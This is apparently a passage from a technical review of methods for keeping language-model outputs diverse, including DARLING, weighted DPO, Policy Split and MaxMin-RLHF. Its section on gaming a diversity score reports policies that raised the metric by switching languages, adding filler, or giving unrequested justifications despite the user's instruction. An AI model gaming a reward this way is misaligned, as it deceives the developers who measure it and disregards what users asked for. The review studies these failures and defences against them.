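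Multiplying quality by distinctness also counteracts the tendency of common answers to become more common. Suppose there are two kinds of answer, with qualities of 1.0 and 0.8, and no KL penalty. Ordinary training would eventually produce only the first kind. With DARLING, an answer's expected distinctness equals the other kind's share of the output, so the two kinds earn equal rewards when the first makes up about 56% of the output (1.0 × 0.44 ≈ 0.8 × 0.56).

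However, multiplication works only if the quality scale has a meaningful zero. Bradley–Terry training fixes only the differences between scores, so a reward model might give a poor answer a score of −2. Multiplying that score by 2/3 would raise it to −1.33 and reward the answer for being repetitive. Rubric scores between 0 and 1 avoid this problem.

The next table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on 10,000 chat prompts. The win rates are based on GPT-4o's judgments, and the last column shows the number of answers with different meanings on a test called NoveltyBench.

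| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Creative writing win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 7.1% | 5.28 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 54.4% | 4.34 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Quality + distinctness | 53.2% | 69.2% | 5.23 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

Adding the quality and diversity rewards worked nearly as well as multiplying them once Li and colleagues put both on the same scale. DARLING also omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the fairest baseline is the version of GRPO that omits it too. DARLING's creative writing win rate is less than a percentage point higher than that baseline's, but it gives more than twice as many distinct answers. Most of the reported quality gain on creative writing therefore comes from dropping the division, and the diversity reward mainly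 adds variety. The diversity reward did little harm to quality. The win rate on a set of hard prompts fell from 33.9% with ordinary GRPO to 31.1% with DARLING, but the margins of error overlap.

In one test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded stories against a general rubric, and DARLING did best on originality and avoiding clichés. No people judged the outputs in these tests. The training reward came from a reward model or, in maths, from a program that checked answers. In maths, DARLING's first-attempt accuracy was 3.5 and 1.9 points higher than GRPO's for two model sizes, and its chance of solving a problem within 128 attempts was 7.6 and 10.2 points higher.

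Later papers vary the formula. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* measures the diversity of a whole group of answers by the determinant of their similarity matrix. For two answers with cosine similarity c, the determinant is 1 − c², which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they are unrelated. *Creative Priming* (2026) uses a baseline that multiplies quality by diversity and, optionally, by each answer's distance from a fixed set of reference answers.

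### Weighting unusual human stories

DivPO and DARLING can choose only among answers that the model already writes. *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) instead used human stories for training. They came from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, where several people often answer the same prompt. In each training pair, the story with more upvotes was preferred.

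Chung and colleagues multiplied the ordinary DPO loss for each pair of stories by the preferred story's deviation, which is its average embedding distance from the other stories for the same prompt. They first rescaled the deviations so that the smallest was 0 and the average was 1. With four stories, deviations of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 could become weights of 0, 1, 1 and 2. Pairs in which the most typical story is preferred then have no effect on training, while pairs in which the most unusual story is preferred count double. An unusual story with few upvotes does not benefit, because its deviation is used only when it is the preferred story.

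The best model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, produced stories about as diverse as the human ones, and its quality score was close to those of the best commercial models. The scores came from a reward model trained to predict upvotes, which gave higher scores to the commercial models than to the human writers. The forum's average story may well be weaker than the commercial models' stories, but expert readers might also disagree with the votes.

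Chung and colleagues also judged sets of stories themselves. Five of them compared summaries of four stories from one model with summaries of four from another, without knowing which model was which.

| Comparison | More diverse set | Set with the best story |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted DPO against GPT-4o | 100% to 0% | 68% to 24% |
| Weighted DPO against ordinary DPO | 62% to 26% | 50% to 34% |

The second row shows the effect of the weights alone. The difference in quality isn't statistically significant. The difference in diversity is, but the judges agreed with each other only slightly better than chance. The much larger gap with GPT-4o is probably due in large part to the human training data, since even ordinary DPO on these stories produced more variety than the commercial models.

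One prompt was "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now." All four of GPT-4o's stories were about a new leader's self-doubt. The weighted model wrote one story about a bear prince facing an arranged marriage and another about a child who meets supernatural beings while diving. The diving story has no obvious link to the prompt, though the link may have been lost in the one-sentence summary. Some of the added variety could therefore come from straying from the prompt.

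The method also needs several stories per prompt. When each prompt had at most four, quality fell, possibly because too many pairs had a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored quality but reduced diversity somewhat.

### One model with two modes

Training a model for variety may lower its accuracy on tasks with one right answer. In *Policy Split*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to work in two modes. A standing instruction to look for unusual approaches, given at the start of the conversation, switches on the high-entropy mode. Without the instruction, the model works normally.

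Qwen3 models trained on 20,000 maths problems, writing half of the answers in each GRPO group in a normal mode and half in a high-entropy mode. The normal mode's reward depended only on correct answers. The high-entropy mode had an extra term that favoured tokens that were improbable in both modes. This term could change a token's advantage by at most 1.5%, so it couldn't turn a penalty for a wrong answer into a reward. Each mode also trained on the other's answers, which let the normal mode learn from new solutions and helped keep the high-entropy mode coherent.

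The table gives creative-writing results for the 8-billion-parameter model. Scores in the first column are higher when stories share fewer phrases. GPT-5 gave the scores in the other columns.

| Model | Difference in phrasing | Creativity | Originality | Narrative flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.3 | 57.7 | 48.6 | 69.8 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 60.3 | 55.3 | 47.3 | 68.6 |
| Policy Split, normal mode | 61.7 | 57.9 | 48.5 | 68.1 |
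| Policy Split, high-entropy mode | 65.3 | 62.5 | 55.3 | 70.5 |

The high-entropy mode improved every score in the table but lowered accuracy. It averaged 71.5% on maths, science and general knowledge, compared with 73.9% for the original model and 75.2% for the normal mode. Users can avoid this loss by choosing the mode that suits the task.

The table doesn't include the original model with the high-entropy instruction, which itself asks for new ideas. Yao and colleagues report that the instruction alone barely changes the original model's entropy, but it might still have raised GPT-5's ratings of the stories. No people rated them. Training measured quality only by maths answers, so the experiment doesn't show how the two modes would develop under a rubric for fiction.

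### How much variety to aim for

These methods mostly treat more variety as better, as long as quality doesn't drop. Skobelev and colleagues instead aim to match the variety of human answers. If 90% of people answer yes to a survey question, a model that simulates them but says yes only half the time is inaccurate because its answers are too varied.

The chance that two answers match is the sum of the squared shares of each answer. People split 90% to 10% between two answers, so their chance is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The model splits evenly, so its chance is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. The model's rate is 0.61 times the human rate, and any ratio below 1 means the model is too varied. Two Qwen models were too varied on programming problems, while two Gemma models were not varied enough. A diversity bonus would have moved the Qwen models further from the human level.

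Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on human answers corrected both faults. After about 3,000 survey answers, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for all four models on all three surveys. On programs, median ratios both above and below 1 moved closer to 1. Smaller amounts of data could make the results worse, as when one Qwen model's ratio on an American survey rose to 2.22 before it recovered.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the difference between the two matching probabilities is at most

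√KL(people ‖ model)

Here the divergence measures the model's distance from the human distribution, not from a reference model. A divergence of 0.01 limits the difference to 0.1. Fine-tuning on human answers reduces this divergence, so with enough data the model's variety has to approach the human level. Fine-tuning reduced variety in Olmo 3, but the worked answers it was trained on came from a few other models instead of many people.

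A model can have a ratio of 1 and still give the wrong answers. If people choose three options 50%, 30% and 20% of the time and a model chooses them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time, both have a matching probability of 0.38, even though the model most often chooses the option people choose least. The study didn't test fiction or use a reward for quality. For a medical question, a sensible target would be the variety among sound answers, because the full range of human answers includes dangerous mistakes.

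### Separate rewards for separate groups

If groups of people want different things, averaging their preferences hides the disagreement before training begins. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that a single reward can't adequately represent such a population. Their method sorts the preference data into groups, fits a reward model to each group, and trains the policy to do as well as possible for whichever group is worst off. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) writes the quantity to maximise as

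(lowest average reward of any group) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

Suppose that 60% of people give answer A a reward of 1 and answer B a reward of 0, and the other 40% do the reverse. Both groups give a compromise answer, C, a reward of 0.55. The table shows what the best policy does when β is close to zero.

| Method | Best policy |
|---|---|
| One averaged reward | Always A |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Always C |
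| A separate policy for each group, chosen at random by group size | A 60% of the time, B 40% |

MaxMin-RLHF treats the groups more evenly here, but it produces no more variety than the averaged reward. Without C, it would give A half the time and B the other half. It therefore preserves variety only when no single answer suits everyone reasonably well. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) recommends random sampling from separate policies for creative work, because this preserves the population's variety over repeated use.

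Chakraborty and colleagues report good results with GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2 when preferences conflicted. But according to *MPO* (2025), balancing competing objectives makes training unstable, and fitting several reward models and then running RL takes substantial resources. The paper proposes combining preferences after training instead. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) keeps a separate preference model for each group and compares ways of combining their rewards, including with weights that change during training.

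Much of the newer work tries to give each group or user a different answer. Some methods estimate a person's reward from a few of their choices by comparing it with other people's. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several methods from 2026, such as VISPA, which selects and activates values automatically. These methods may not help readers who want varied stories, because a model could adapt well to each user and still give that user the same story every time.

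Separate rewards could also preserve disagreement among experts, such as physicians who would give the same criterion different weights. But some preferences may not be worth preserving. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) accepts the criticism of a single averaged target but argues for a fixed minimum standard first, which it acknowledges would exclude many preferences that people hold.

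### Gaming a diversity score

A policy can raise a diversity score without offering the reader anything new. Li and colleagues found this when they replaced the classifier in their method, DARLING, with a count of four-token phrases that appeared in no other answer in the group. In maths, the policy often switched to another language or added remarks about how hard the problem was. Its first-attempt accuracy was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for ordinary GRPO and 26.9% for DARLING. In writing, GPT-4o still rated the results favourably, but the number of distinct answers was only 3.59.

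A classifier that compares meanings prevents this trick but may allow others. Li and colleagues asked for one online shop that sells leather wallets, without the reasoning. The original 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered "Amazon" four times. After DARLING training, it named three shops in four replies, but justified each at length despite the request. Two replies recommended the same shop for different reasons, which Li and colleagues count as meaningfully different, though many shoppers would not.

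Tests are unlikely to reveal such tricks when they measure nearly the same thing that training favoured.

| Method | What training favours | How the study measured diversity |
|---|---|---|
| DivPO | Rare words or improbable answers | Mainly the number of different words or values |
| DARLING | Different clusters, according to a classifier | Different clusters, according to a classifier trained on the same labels |
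| Weighted DPO | Distance between embeddings | Distance between the same embeddings, and human judgement |
| Policy Split | Improbable tokens | Differences in phrasing |

One defence against gaming a diversity reward is to reward variety only in good answers, as DivPO's threshold and DARLING's multiplication are meant to do. This depends on the quality score, because if the judge accepts padded answers, it will also accept answers that differ only in their padding. Policy Split strictly limits the extra term, which reduces how much a policy can gain by gaming it. If the target is the level of variety in human writing, a policy gains nothing by exceeding it, although it could still reach that level with the wrong content.

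Developers can also try to keep outputs diverse without a diversity reward. In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) taught models to mark stretches of text in which they write more like a base model. Annotators found the results more creative than those of the ordinary post-trained models in 70.3% of cases. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) changed supervised fine-tuning so that annotations anchor the meaning of what the model writes. With a 2.5-billion-parameter model, this closed about 85% of the gap in story diversity between the fine-tuned model and its base model, without lowering scores on standard knowledge and reasoning tests.

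None of the experiments with DivPO, DARLING, weighted DPO or Policy Split used an expert-written rubric as the training reward. The closest test is in the RcRL work, where a bonus for stories unlike the rest of the group lowered win rates. A rubric could supply the quality score in DivPO or DARLING, but the policy could then exploit both the criteria and the diversity measure.

The usual measures also miss some repetition. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that models trained to preserve diversity still converged on the same emotional arcs and types of opening. It tentatively suggests that training exploits and amplifies preferences hidden in the data. The human judges in Chung and colleagues' study could not have noticed repeated openings, because they read summaries of the stories.
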